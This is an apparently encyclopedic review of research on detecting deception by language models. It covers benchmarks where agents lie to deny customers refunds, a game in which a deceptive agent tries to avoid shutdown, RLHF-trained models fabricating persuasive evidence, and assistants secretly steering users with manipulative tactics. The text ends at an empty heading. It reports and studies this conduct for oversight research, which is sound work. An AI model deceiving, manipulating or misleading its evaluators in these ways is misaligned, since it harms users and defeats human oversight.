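# How well people and automated judges detect deception by language models

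## What is being detected, and how detection is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting which words come next. Some of what they write is false, and some of the false statements serve a goal. For example, a model working as a customer-service agent might invent a refund rule that saves its company money, or a model playing a game of hidden identities might deny being the traitor. Researchers have begun to test whether a judge, either a person or a second language model, notices such statements. The judge may or may not have reason to expect a lie. Psychologists have run similar tests on human liars for much longer (the oldest study in the standard review dates from 1941), and much of the vocabulary and scoring comes from their work.

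Results from different studies are hard to compare because researchers use "deception" to mean several different things, and because a judge can look good on one score and useless on another.

### What counts as deception

A lie is a statement that contradicts what the speaker knows, or what the speaker would say under neutral questioning. The second half of the definition allows it to cover machines. On the usual philosophical account, a liar disbelieves the statement and intends someone else to believe it. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion and deception by language models, note that scholars disagree over whether these systems have beliefs or intentions at all. Some researchers therefore count any false or misleading output as deception. A drawback, according to Jones and Bergen, is that this groups random falsehoods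 with those that appear only when they are advantageous. They call the latter strategic deception: the system can produce true output when instructions or incentives favour it, but selectively produces false output when they favour that. An experimenter can test for this pattern without settling what the model believes.

A hallucination is a false statement by a model that does not know it is false. If an agent misreads a policy and refuses a valid refund, the customer loses as much money as if the agent had lied. For this kind of reason, Jones and Bergen include hallucination in their broad sense of deception, though they concede that "incidental falsehoods" might be a better name. Comparing a statement with the facts catches both lies and hallucinations but cannot tell them apart, whereas looking for signs of concealment should, in principle, catch only the lies.

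Deception does not require a false sentence. A customer service agent might offer store credit or a replacement without mentioning that the customer is entitled to a card refund. Everything the agent said is true, but the customer is left with a false belief. This is deception by omission rather than a lie, and it is harder to score because there is no false sentence to mark.

In hidden-role games such as Mafia and Werewolf, the rules give some players a secret side, and everyone agrees to this before playing. These players usually have to deceive to win, but they can go several turns without saying anything untrue, so knowing a player's role isn't enough to determine whether a particular statement is true.

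Detecting deception is a separate task from detecting whether a machine wrote a text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to say which online self-descriptions (dating profiles, job profiles, pages of rental hosts) came from a language model. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. This accuracy is similar to the lie-detection results below, but participants were judging who wrote the text, not whether it was honest. A description of a flat can be accurate or fraudulent whether a person or a machine wrote it.

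### Where the ground truth comes from

To score a verdict of "lie" or "truth", an experimenter must compare it with an independent fact, called the ground truth. Studies of language models establish this by instructing the model to lie or tell the truth, by giving it an incentive to lie and checking what it knows, by assigning it a role, or by relying on human opinion.

The simplest method is to instruct the model to deceive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this in one condition of KnownLieBench, its benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. In the refund version, the prompt gives the agent the role of a retention specialist, orders it to deny that a card refund is available, and supplies sample excuses. The order alone is a poor label for whether the model lied, because models do not always comply. GPT-5.5 told no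 scored lies under these orders and Claude Opus 4.8 lied in at most 1.6% of conversations at any setting, while Gemma-3-12B lied in 95 to 100%. Labelling every conversation by its prompt would count the honest ones as lies and mark a judge wrong for calling them honest. Lies told under instruction are also little evidence of what a model does when nobody has asked it to lie.

The main condition of KnownLieBench addresses that second problem by combining an incentive with a knowledge check. Its 112 cases are based on written rules in areas such as airline refunds, security deposits and vehicle recalls. The customer is entitled to the remedy in 64 of them, and a refusal is correct in the other 48. Before the conversation starts, the model under test reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer should get, with no customer or business interest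 involved. Only the valid claims on which it answers correctly are scored. The model, now acting as the agent, then receives a private note saying, for instance, that cash refunds count against its performance record. The note does not mention lying. After at most ten turns, a second model, GPT-5.1, reads the transcript and marks any false statements. A statement counts as a lie only if GPT-5.1 can quote the agent's exact words.

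The check removes a real confound, since one model, GLM-5.2, failed it on about 11% of the valid claims, and its errors there could otherwise have been counted as lies. But the check only establishes that the agent knew of the customer's entitlement. It doesn't establish, for example, that an agent that invents a processing fee knew there was none. In a third of the 613 conversations that the benchmark counts as lies under incentive (from the fifteen models with stored transcripts), the agent did mention the rightful remedy at some point. Leaving those out lowers the average lie rate from 21.9% to 14.7%. However, false claims appeared in no more than 2.1% of conversations when the prompt just asked for accuracy, so confusion probably explains few of the false claims made under incentive. The benchmark doesn't count pure omission, because there is no false statement to quote. The final label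 also depends on a language model's reading of the transcript, which is a separate difficulty.

Labelling agents by role avoids the need to grade each sentence. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) built a detective game in which a person questions two language-model agents about an incident and then decides which one to shut off. The software randomly picks one agent to receive a prompt that permits it to deceive, while the other is told to answer truthfully. The player is right if they choose the agent permitted to deceive. This label is unambiguous for the agent but gives little information about individual answers, because the deceptive agent may lie or tell the truth, and the truthful agent is not always forthcoming. In a scenario about stolen bank passwords, the truthful agent has suffered an embarrassing shutdown and discloses it only under pressure. Chance accuracy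 is 50%, and because the player knows that exactly one of the two agents may deceive, a general tendency to trust everybody cannot lower the score.

When no record or role shows whether a statement is deceptive, researchers can ask people to read the texts and vote, then treat the majority opinion as the truth. These labels reflect which statements look deceptive to readers. People recognise lies badly, as the next figures show, so a detector that matches the labels may have learned mostly to reproduce human suspicion, including its mistakes. The labels are therefore weak evidence for claims about lies, though they are a reasonable basis for claims about readers' impressions.

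### The scores

Suppose a judge reads a set of statements and calls each one a lie or the truth. The base rate *p* is the share of the statements that are lies. The detection rate *h* is the share of the lies that the judge catches, and the accuracy on truths *t* is the share of true statements that the judge accepts. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common lies and truths are:

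accuracy = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

None of these numbers means much alone. A judge can reach a detection rate of 100% by calling every statement a lie. Calling every statement true gives a detection rate of zero, but accuracy is still 50% when half the statements are lies and 95% when only 5% are.

Truth bias is the tendency to call statements true more often than they are, and lie bias is the reverse. The share of "true" verdicts is *p* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*) × *t*, and the bias is the gap between that share and the actual share of truths, 1 − *p*. For anyone who has to act on an accusation, another quantity matters more, the share of accusations that are right:

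share right = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*))

Machine-learning researchers call this precision.

A judge can raise the detection rate by becoming more suspicious, but will then accuse more truthful speakers too. When a detector gives each statement a numerical score, researchers often separate skill from suspicion by reporting the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truth, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off or on the base rate, so it cannot show what share of accusations will be right at the cut-off someone actually uses.

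Agreement between raters needs its own measure, since two people who both call nearly everything true will agree most of the time without having noticed anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed rate of agreement and *E* the rate that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each label, then

kappa = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

If two raters each call 90% of statements true, they are expected to agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Researchers use kappa to compare an automated judge with human readers, but two raters can have a high kappa and both be wrong. Jakesch and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. Their participants shared the same mistaken rules of thumb,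 so they agreed with one another slightly but reliably more than chance (0.07) while their accuracy stayed near 50%.

### The human baseline

The usual reference point for human lie detection is Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The judges, mostly college students, saw, heard or read statements by strangers, typically 52 seconds long. They had no training, no polygraph and no chance to check anything. On average they were right 53.98% of the time. They correctly judged 61.34% of the true statements and 47.55% of the lies.

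The average varies unusually little across samples. Accuracy was above 50% in more than three quarters of them and above 60% in fewer than one in seven. People whose work is supposed to make them good at spotting lies did no better than students. The medium made some difference, which is relevant to machines that communicate in writing. Judges did worst with silent video. They did better with written transcripts, and those results did not differ significantly from the results with sound recordings or video with sound, so judges do not seem to lose much accuracy when they can't see or hear the speaker.

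Bond and DePaulo also found that in samples where judges caught more lies, they tended to accept fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). Most of the variation between studies in who catches lies therefore reflects how suspicious the judges were rather than their ability. Their measure of pure discrimination, d′, averages 0.24. Under the standard assumption that lies and truths produce bell-shaped distributions of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57, which can be compared with the AUCs reported for automated detectors.

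### When lies are rare

In 343 of the 384 samples that Bond and DePaulo pooled, exactly half the statements were lies. Outside the laboratory the proportion is usually lower, and this changes what a verdict is worth. Suppose a judge with the average rates reads 1,000 statements of which 50 are lies:

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Truths | 370 | 580 | 950 |
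| Total | 394 | 606 | 1,000 |

The judge catches about 24 lies and wrongly labels about 370 true statements as lies. About 6% of its accusations are correct, compared with the nearly 56% that Bond and DePaulo found in samples with equal numbers of lies and truths. Its accuracy rises from 54% to about 60% only because more of the statements are true, and a judge who called every statement true would be 95% accurate.

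Much better detectors have the same problem. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of lies and 90% of truths (an AUC of around 0.965, on the assumption above) would catch 45 of the 50 lies but also flag 95 honest statements, so about two thirds of the statements it flagged would be honest. For a monitor that reads millions of messages from a language model, accuracy on truths may well matter more than the detection rate.

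The example assumes that the judge's two rates stay the same when lies become rarer, which is doubtful for people. With 50 lies in 1,000 statements, the judge in the table calls 61% of the statements true, although 95% of them are. The same rates that amount to a truth bias in the laboratory would then amount to a strong lie bias. People don't normally accuse four in ten speakers of lying, and the rates come from people whom an experimenter had asked to look for lies.

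### Weak cues and the truth default

Psychologists have offered two main explanations for people's poor record at detecting lies. The older one is that people look for the wrong signs, and the other is that liars give little away. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested these against each other in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* They used Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which each cue, such as the amount of detail in a story, has one correlation with actual lying and another with judges' verdicts. A judge can fail because the cues carry little information, because the judge applies them inconsistently, or because the judge relies on the wrong cues.

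Liars give fewer details, and people rightly judge less detailed accounts to be more deceptive. The amount of detail correlates at −0.20 with actual deception and at −0.37 with judgments of deception. Across all the cues, there was a strong match between those that indicate deception and those that influence people's judgments. People all over the world name averted eyes as the sign of a liar, but averted eyes had only a weak connection with the judgments they made. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that the cues are weak. An earlier review had examined 158 cues, and nearly three quarters had no relation to lying, according to the count in *I Told You So!*, a 2026 study of beliefs about verbal cues. The same study rates features of content, such as detail and consistency, as better indicators than body language.

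The other explanation concerns the listener. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine (2014) proposed that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. This is a stronger claim than truth bias because, by Levine's summary, the thought that the speaker might be lying does not even come to mind. He considers the default useful, even though it means people are occasionally fooled, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time.

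If this is right, the 54% figure is a poor guide to accuracy in everyday life, because asking someone to judge honesty is itself a trigger for suspicion. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, puts the accuracy of unprompted people facing a lie "near zero, not 54%". His favourite evidence is informal. Research assistants often pose as fellow participants in psychology experiments, and the real participants almost never suspect it. Making people suspicious does not improve their overall accuracy, because they catch more lies but also reject more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel. According to Levine, people do better when they attend to content in context, by checking statements against facts, asking what the speaker stands to gain, and knowing the subject. Judges in most laboratory studies cannot do any of this.

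No judge can extract more information than the cues contain, whether the speaker is a person or a language model. But the evidence that the cues are weak comes from measurements on people, and some of the better cues, such as a higher voice and wider pupils, require a body. A language model's lies could leave stronger traces in its wording than a person's do, or none, and this could vary between models. The 54% figure therefore doesn't predict how well people will detect lies by language models.

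The main mechanism in truth-default theory is the listener's tendency to believe what they are told, and the listener is still human when the speaker is a chatbot. But Levine formulated the theory for communication between people, and he argues that the default is sensible because people are usually honest. Users might trust a chatbot less than a stranger because they have heard that it makes things up, or they might trust it more. Levine also holds that people who judge intuitively go by a speaker's overall manner, and he calls smooth liars and awkward truth-tellers "mismatched" because their manner misleads nearly everyone. A model that writes in the same fluent, helpful tone whether or not its statement is true would be mismatched every time it lies. The theory doesn't predict the bias of a judge that is itself a language model, so experimenters have to measure it.

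## Experiments in which people are asked to find the AI's lie

The most direct test of whether people can detect a deceptive language model is RogueAI, the detective game in which a player questions two agents and shuts off the one they think is the deceiver. Other experiments ask people to pick out false news or to decide whether a model's answer to a hard question is right. In all of these experiments, the judges know that some of what they read may be false. Even so, their accuracy ranges from below chance to almost 90%.

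### Questioning two agents

Candussio and colleagues ran RogueAI on a shared computer for three days at an Italian-language science festival and gave visitors no training beyond the rules. Visitors started 467 games and finished 415. Most of those who quit had asked one question or none.

Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The player could ask each agent up to four questions, in any order, and could stop early. Neither agent saw the other's questions or answers. The three cases were an offensive email, a theft of bank passwords, and a break-in at a research facility by someone impersonating a superhero. According to its prompt, each agent would survive only if it persuaded the detective to shut off the other agent. The deceptive agent's prompt usually also included permission to lie and a warning about the risk of getting caught.

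Players chose the deceptive agent in 235 of the 415 games (56.6%), compared with 50% expected from guessing. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 61%, so players probably did slightly better than guessing. However, the games may not have been independent, because visitors could play more than once and the software did not record who was playing. In that case, the interval would be somewhat wider.

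Asking more questions did not help. Players who asked all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Accuracy was lowest in the superhero case, at 46.7%, but the differences between the three cases could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Candussio and colleagues also found that players asked both agents nearly the same questions in about two thirds of the games. This is a sensible way to look for discrepancies, but it had no clear relation to success. Players who asked about specific facts, such as times or access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, and those who didn't were right 59.5% of the time. Players accused an agent outright in 37% of games. Accuracy was 50.6% in those games and 60.2% in the rest. A gap that large between groups of this size would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it is only a hint that accusing is a bad tactic. Players who accuse may have already made up their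 minds.

The deceptive agent wrote differently from the truthful one. Its answers averaged 71 words, compared with 75 for the truthful agent. It used a hedging expression such as "perhaps" or "I don't remember" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17%, and it asked the detective questions in return three times as often. Candussio and colleagues also describe it as less helpful, but they infer this from the hedges and counter-questions and did not measure helpfulness separately. They trained a logistic regression (a simple statistical model that combines several measurements into one prediction) on answer length, hedges, question marks and ellipses. It correctly identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games not used in training. Always shutting off the agent with the shorter answers would have been right 60.8% of the time.

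The differences that the statistical model detected were not obvious to the players. The model learned from several hundred games labeled with the correct solutions, all using the same three cases and the same underlying language model. A festival visitor typically had a handful of answers from each agent and no feedback until the game was over. Players could not notice a difference of four words per answer in so small a sample, and most of the deceptive agent's answers contained no hedge at all.

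The signature may also come from the prompts rather than from deception. In all three cases, the deceptive agent was instructed to divert the conversation if the detective asked a particular incriminating question. A model that follows this instruction will tend to answer questions with questions. The truthful agent was instructed to be transparent and to explain anything it left out, which takes more words. A differently worded prompt might make the deceptive agent wordier and more confident than the truthful one, and the 75.6% model would then label the wrong agent as deceptive.

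The public pilot has other limits. The players' ages and experience with chatbots are unknown, and the results cover only one language and one model. The paper's totals are also slightly inconsistent. It reports 1,876 turns but analyses 2,269 answers, and only the larger number fits its average of 5.5 questions per game. None of this affects the count of 235 correct verdicts, which is the most reliable number in the study.

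### Judging false news and posts

In misinformation research, people judge a text without being able to question its source. Visitors to the website JudgeGPT read short news items and set one slider for whether each item is fake or legitimate and another for whether a person or a machine wrote it. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) analysed 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people, covering items from six language models. Their conclusion that people cannot tell is about whether a person or a machine wrote an item, not whether the item is fake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average authorship score for each model was between 0.44 and 0.55, and human-written items scored about the same.

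Even as evidence about authorship, this finding is weaker than it sounds, because about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

On authenticity, *Can Humans Tell?* reports that the scores of machine-written and human-written items overlap, but not how often people recognised a false item as false. A follow-up, Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), reports this from 2,438 judgments by 504 people. Overall accuracy was 68.1% for spotting fakes and 58.4% for spotting machine authorship. On machine-written items alone, participants accepted 65.8% of the true ones and rejected 75.1% of the false ones. Both figures are well above half, so the result was not just a bias towards calling items fake. Participants did clearly better than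 the 54% that is typical when people judge human speakers.

Participants judged authenticity more accurately in slow judgments (74.1%) than in fast ones (67.3%). Accuracy fell from 71.2% over a participant's first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30. Loth and colleagues call both patterns exploratory. They didn't adjust for differences between participants, and the people who continued past twenty items may differ from those who stopped earlier.

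Some of the JudgeGPT numbers are inconsistent. *Can Humans Tell?* reports that each person judged at least five items, but 1,054 people judging five items each would have produced 5,270 judgments, more than twice the stated total. In an earlier analysis of 918 judgments, Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), text from GPT-4 was far more human-like than the rest, with a score of 0.20, but a few months later its score was in the same narrow band as those of all the other models. Both papers report that people familiar with fake news judged authenticity more accurately (a correlation of 0.29), but in *Interrupting the Chain*, the correlations between familiarity and accuracy are all below 0.12. Accuracy of around 70% on authenticity is a reasonable rough estimate, but the more detailed results may not hold.

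Participants in an older experiment were much more accurate. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people Twitter posts by people and posts by GPT-3, a model from 2020, on subjects such as vaccines and autism, homeopathy for cancer, and the flat Earth. Participants recognised 92% of the false posts by people and 89% of the false posts by GPT-3. They accepted 84% of GPT-3's true posts as true, but only 72% of the true posts by people. They correctly judged whether a person or GPT-3 had written a post about half the time.

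The title's claim rests partly on the three-point difference between human-written and machine-written false posts. That difference was statistically significant across respondents, but there were only 55 posts of each type, and a different set might have given a different gap. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024), the difference went the other way, with participants misjudging 49.6% of the human-written fakes and 36.3% of the machine-written ones. Which kind is harder to spot seems to depend on which fakes the researchers chose.

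Detection also depends a good deal on what the reader already knows. Most adults have heard that vaccines do not cause autism, and can reject a post that claims otherwise without examining how it is written. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, largely removed that advantage by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite ten real articles about South African news. The model added disinformation about each article's main figure while keeping the tone and length. In one example, it added unnamed insiders who accuse a police commissioner of acting out of a personal grudge. A reader would need to know the story in detail to be sure this was invented.

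The 89 participants rated all twenty articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). Schlippe and colleagues report that ratings differed from the ideal by an average of 2.38 points for fakes (ideal 1) and 1.74 points for true articles (ideal 5). Because the ideals are the ends of the scale, the average ratings must have been 3.38 for the fakes and 3.26 for the true articles, which means participants found the fakes slightly more believable.

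In their main comparison, Schlippe and colleagues describe South Africans as better at recognising true news about their country and worse at recognising fakes. But the South Africans rated both kinds of article higher (3.41 for true and 3.49 for fake) than participants from other countries did (2.92 and 3.19). They were more trusting, and neither group could tell the two kinds apart. The contrast with the vaccine posts is large, though the sample of stories is small.

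### Checking a model's answers

In another group of experiments, a model argues for an answer and a person decides whether to believe it. Researchers run these experiments because they expect people will one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. The best-known examples date from 2024 and used models that are much less capable than today's best models.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The model, GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story, but the human judge could not. In one condition, consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong in half of the cases. In the other, debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds and could attack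 each other's claims. The researchers generated sixteen versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive.

Arguing for an answer that the story contradicts, to a judge who can't see the story, is instructed deception in most respects. However, the judges knew the format and knew that the model might be arguing for the wrong answer. Software also gave them important protection by marking a model's quotation from the story as verified if it matched the text exactly.

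Judges with no help were right 60% of the time, which is better than guessing (50%) because some wrong answers look implausible even to someone who hasn't read the story. They were right 78% of the time with one model (consultancy) and 88% with two (debate). In earlier work, people who had the text in front of them scored 89% on the difficult questions from the same dataset. Consultancy did worse mostly because judges were more easily misled when the model argued for the wrong answer. When Khan and colleagues read through the mistakes in consultancy, they found that the judge had usually failed to draw out the quotations that would have exposed the wrong answer, which an opponent in a debate has every reason to supply.

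Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations, so the judges were not typical members of the public. The test phase used only 47 questions per judge and produced 953 judgments in total. Khan and colleagues note that Michael and colleagues (2023), who used the same kind of task, found no benefit from debates between language models, so the result may depend on having strong debaters.

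Evaluators did much worse in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), even though they had the source available. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model by rewarding output that people approve of, or that a stand-in for their approval scores highly. Wen and colleagues suspected that this training might teach a model to look right more often without being right more often.

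The study used questions from the same dataset as Khan and colleagues, again with two possible answers. A small model (Llama-2-7B) picked an answer and argued for it, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could see the passage, but it was typically about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, far too long to read properly in that time. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by another small model was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

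After RLHF the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved of their output more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose as follows:

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

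With the first kind of reward, evaluators misjudged about 58.5% of the reading answers, which is worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator thought of.

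These wrong answers may not be lies, because Wen and colleagues did not check whether the model knew the right answer. A model of this size may often have been mistaken, and under the definitions used here, its false claims could be hallucinations that training had made more persuasive. The experiment measures how well people catch false claims that come with a good argument.

Later work has put the main conclusion in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very likely to reward tricks. They corrected the problems in one of the three set-ups and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general idea that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

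If they are right, the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is still some evidence about people, because evaluators read those arguments and accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones, and a bug in the training doesn't change that. The evaluators' results before RLHF are also informative, and the criticism hardly affects them. Readers who had the passage and a weak model's argument to assess were right only 57 to 59% of the time.

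### What the judges could do

These experiments differ in whether the judge could ask questions, compare two speakers, or check a claim against something outside the speaker's control.

| Experiment | Questions | Two speakers | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candussio and colleagues | Up to 8 | Yes | None | 57% right |
| Loth and colleagues, *Interrupting the Chain* | No | No | Own knowledge | 66% of true and 75% of false machine-written items right |
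| Spitale and colleagues | No | No | Own knowledge, familiar topics | 84% of true and 89% of false GPT-3 posts right |
| Schlippe and colleagues | No | No | Own knowledge, local details | Fakes rated slightly above true articles |
| Khan and colleagues, one model | In some sessions | No | Verified quotations | 78% right |
| Khan and colleagues, two models | In some sessions | Yes | Verified quotations from both sides | 88% right |
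| Wen and colleagues, reading | No | No | Full passage, 3 minutes | 57–59% right before RLHF, 42–52% after |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | No | No | Own tests, 10 minutes | 69% right before RLHF, 54% after |

Asking questions makes little difference to accuracy. RogueAI players did no better with eight questions than with fewer. Khan and colleagues tested this more carefully by comparing debates in which the judge could question the models with debates in which the judge only read the transcript. Accuracy was the same in both, which surprised them because questions should let a judge go straight to whatever is unclear. But each answer is another claim by the same speaker. If a RogueAI player asks where an agent was at 8:45 and the agent gives an alibi, the player has no log to check it against.

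A second speaker helps more, at least under some conditions. Judges scored ten points higher with debate than with consultancy in an experiment that held the stories and the total length of the arguments constant. RogueAI players also had two speakers but did barely better than chance. One difference is that the debaters read and answered each other, so an opponent who knew the story could object to a false claim. Debaters could also support their objections with verified quotations. RogueAI's agents gave separate accounts, and neither could expose the other.

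How well judges could check the claims seems to explain most of the remaining variation in accuracy. Accuracy was high when judges had reliable, easy-to-use facts that they either already knew (vaccines and autism) or saw on the screen (verified quotations). It was near chance when they had only the speaker's word, or a text with errors in details they could not have known. This agrees with Levine's view that people catch lies through content and context rather than the speaker's manner.

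The reading task in Wen and colleagues looks like an exception, because the judges had the whole source and still did badly. They probably had too little time to search it, which made having the source not much better than having none. By contrast, the judges in Khan and colleagues received relevant passages that had already been picked out and verified. That paper reports over a thousand hours of judging for 6,476 judgments, or about nine minutes each if the hours cover all of them. The programming task shows another limit. Running a program is an excellent check in principle, but in a pilot the evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests each, and training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests, so passing them was weak evidence that a program was correct.

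This explanation comes mostly from comparing different experiments, which also differed in their models, their judges and the difficulty of the questions. The newest model in any of them is GPT-4.1, so the results may also not reflect how convincing current models are. Khan and colleagues varied the evidence directly, but used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge instead of people. The judge's accuracy fell when the debaters could only argue and rose when they could only quote. It would be easy to try the same thing with people in RogueAI, by giving half of the players a genuine access log to check the agents' stories against.

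## Experiments in which people are not told that the AI may deceive them

All participants in the experiments above knew that some of what they read might be false. People who ask a chatbot whether to start investing or how to set up a firewall get no such warning. They have to become suspicious on their own before they can judge whether the chatbot is deceiving them, and truth-default theory predicts that they usually won't.

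Asking people during the conversation whether they were just lied to would make them suspicious, so researchers instead measure whether people's beliefs changed, whether they followed the advice, how much they say they trusted the speaker, or whether they flagged a suspicious message without a prompt.

### What these measures can show

Researchers can't tell whether a person noticed a deception from a change in belief alone. Suppose a person rates a claim at 40 out of 100, talks to a chatbot with a hidden agenda, and then rates the claim at 60. They may have noticed nothing, but they may also have noticed the agenda and found the arguments good anyway, or changed their mind just from thinking about the topic for ten minutes. If the rating stays at 40, the person may have seen through the deception, or the arguments may just have been weak.

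Compliance, meaning that people do what the chatbot recommends, has a similar problem. People follow a lot of chatbot advice whether or not it is honest. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a national trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. A high rate of compliance with bad advice is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for good advice. People may also follow advice they distrust because they have no better information.

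Flagging is closer to detection, because a person who flags a message must have noticed something. But some people will notice something and not report it, so the flagging rate probably understates how often people notice. Like any detection rate, it also doesn't measure how often people flag honest messages. Researchers usually ask for ratings of trust or honesty at the end, when the question itself can raise doubts the person didn't have during the conversation.

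### Advice with a hidden agenda

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Participants chose the question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form mentioned that some content might be mildly persuasive, but nobody told them that the assistant might have an agenda.

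In four of the six conditions, the assistant's prompt contained a secret goal and an instruction to steer the user towards it without the user realising. The goal was harmful in two of these (for example, making the user dependent on the chatbot or getting them to spend money) and benign in the other two (for example, encouraging healthy ways of coping). On each turn, the software gave the assistant three manipulative tactics, such as inducing guilt or claiming that an offer is scarce, and the assistant could use one or none. In the remaining two conditions, the assistant had no secret goal and was instructed to give balanced pros and cons. In half of the six conditions, the assistant received a profile of the participant and tailored its replies to it.

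This is instructed deception, and much of it is by omission, because the assistant hides what it is trying to achieve.

Shen and colleagues report that ratings moved by 15.7 points on average. This average covers all six conditions, including the two with a neutral assistant, and counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. Some of the movement is presumably imprecision from setting a slider twice. When movements in opposite directions cancel, the average change is small (about 0.15 standard deviations) and the median is close to zero. The team repeated the experiment with 115 people and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found an average movement of 15.8 points, which has the same limitation.

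The direction of the changes is better evidence. The odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the assistant had a harmful goal. Shen and colleagues describe this as "twice as likely", but doubling the odds less than doubles the probability, raising 40% to 57%, for example. So the assistant's secret goal did influence people, though probably not by much in most conversations.

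The experiment provides little evidence about whether people noticed. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how manipulative the assistant had been, and whether it had pushed them towards something harmful. These ratings would be the most relevant data on detection, but Shen and colleagues do not report them. It is also unclear how many participants ended up with a false belief about the topic. For example, one of the statements was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, and someone who came to agree with it more strongly would not necessarily be wrong. The clearest false belief is that the assistant was impartial.

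Readers who looked for the steering could see it in the transcripts. Two trained annotators rated 17 conversations for how strongly the assistant pursued a hidden goal. Conversations in which the assistant had a secret goal averaged 4.5 out of 5, and the others averaged 1.4. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. Unlike the annotators, the participants were trying to get advice.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether manipulative language predicts belief change. They had GPT-4o score every conversation with prompts from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was reliably related to how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Correctly detecting manipulative language may therefore not reveal whether the user was harmed. However, the analysis measured how far beliefs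 moved in either direction, so a participant who moved away from the assistant's secret goal would count the same as one who moved towards it. The relationship might be stronger if the analysis counted only movement towards the goal.

Shen and colleagues report that Sabour and colleagues (2025) found that people shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions when an assistant had a hidden manipulative objective. Assistants that were also given explicit psychological strategies had little more effect than those given only the objective.

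Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations by language models lead people to change their beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations do. The comparison shows that the effect doesn't come merely from reading an explanation, but it doesn't show that deceptive explanations are better arguments. If a reader already doubts a false headline, only a deceptive explanation gives them a reason to change their mind, because an honest one agrees with them.

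### Advice that people follow while doubting it

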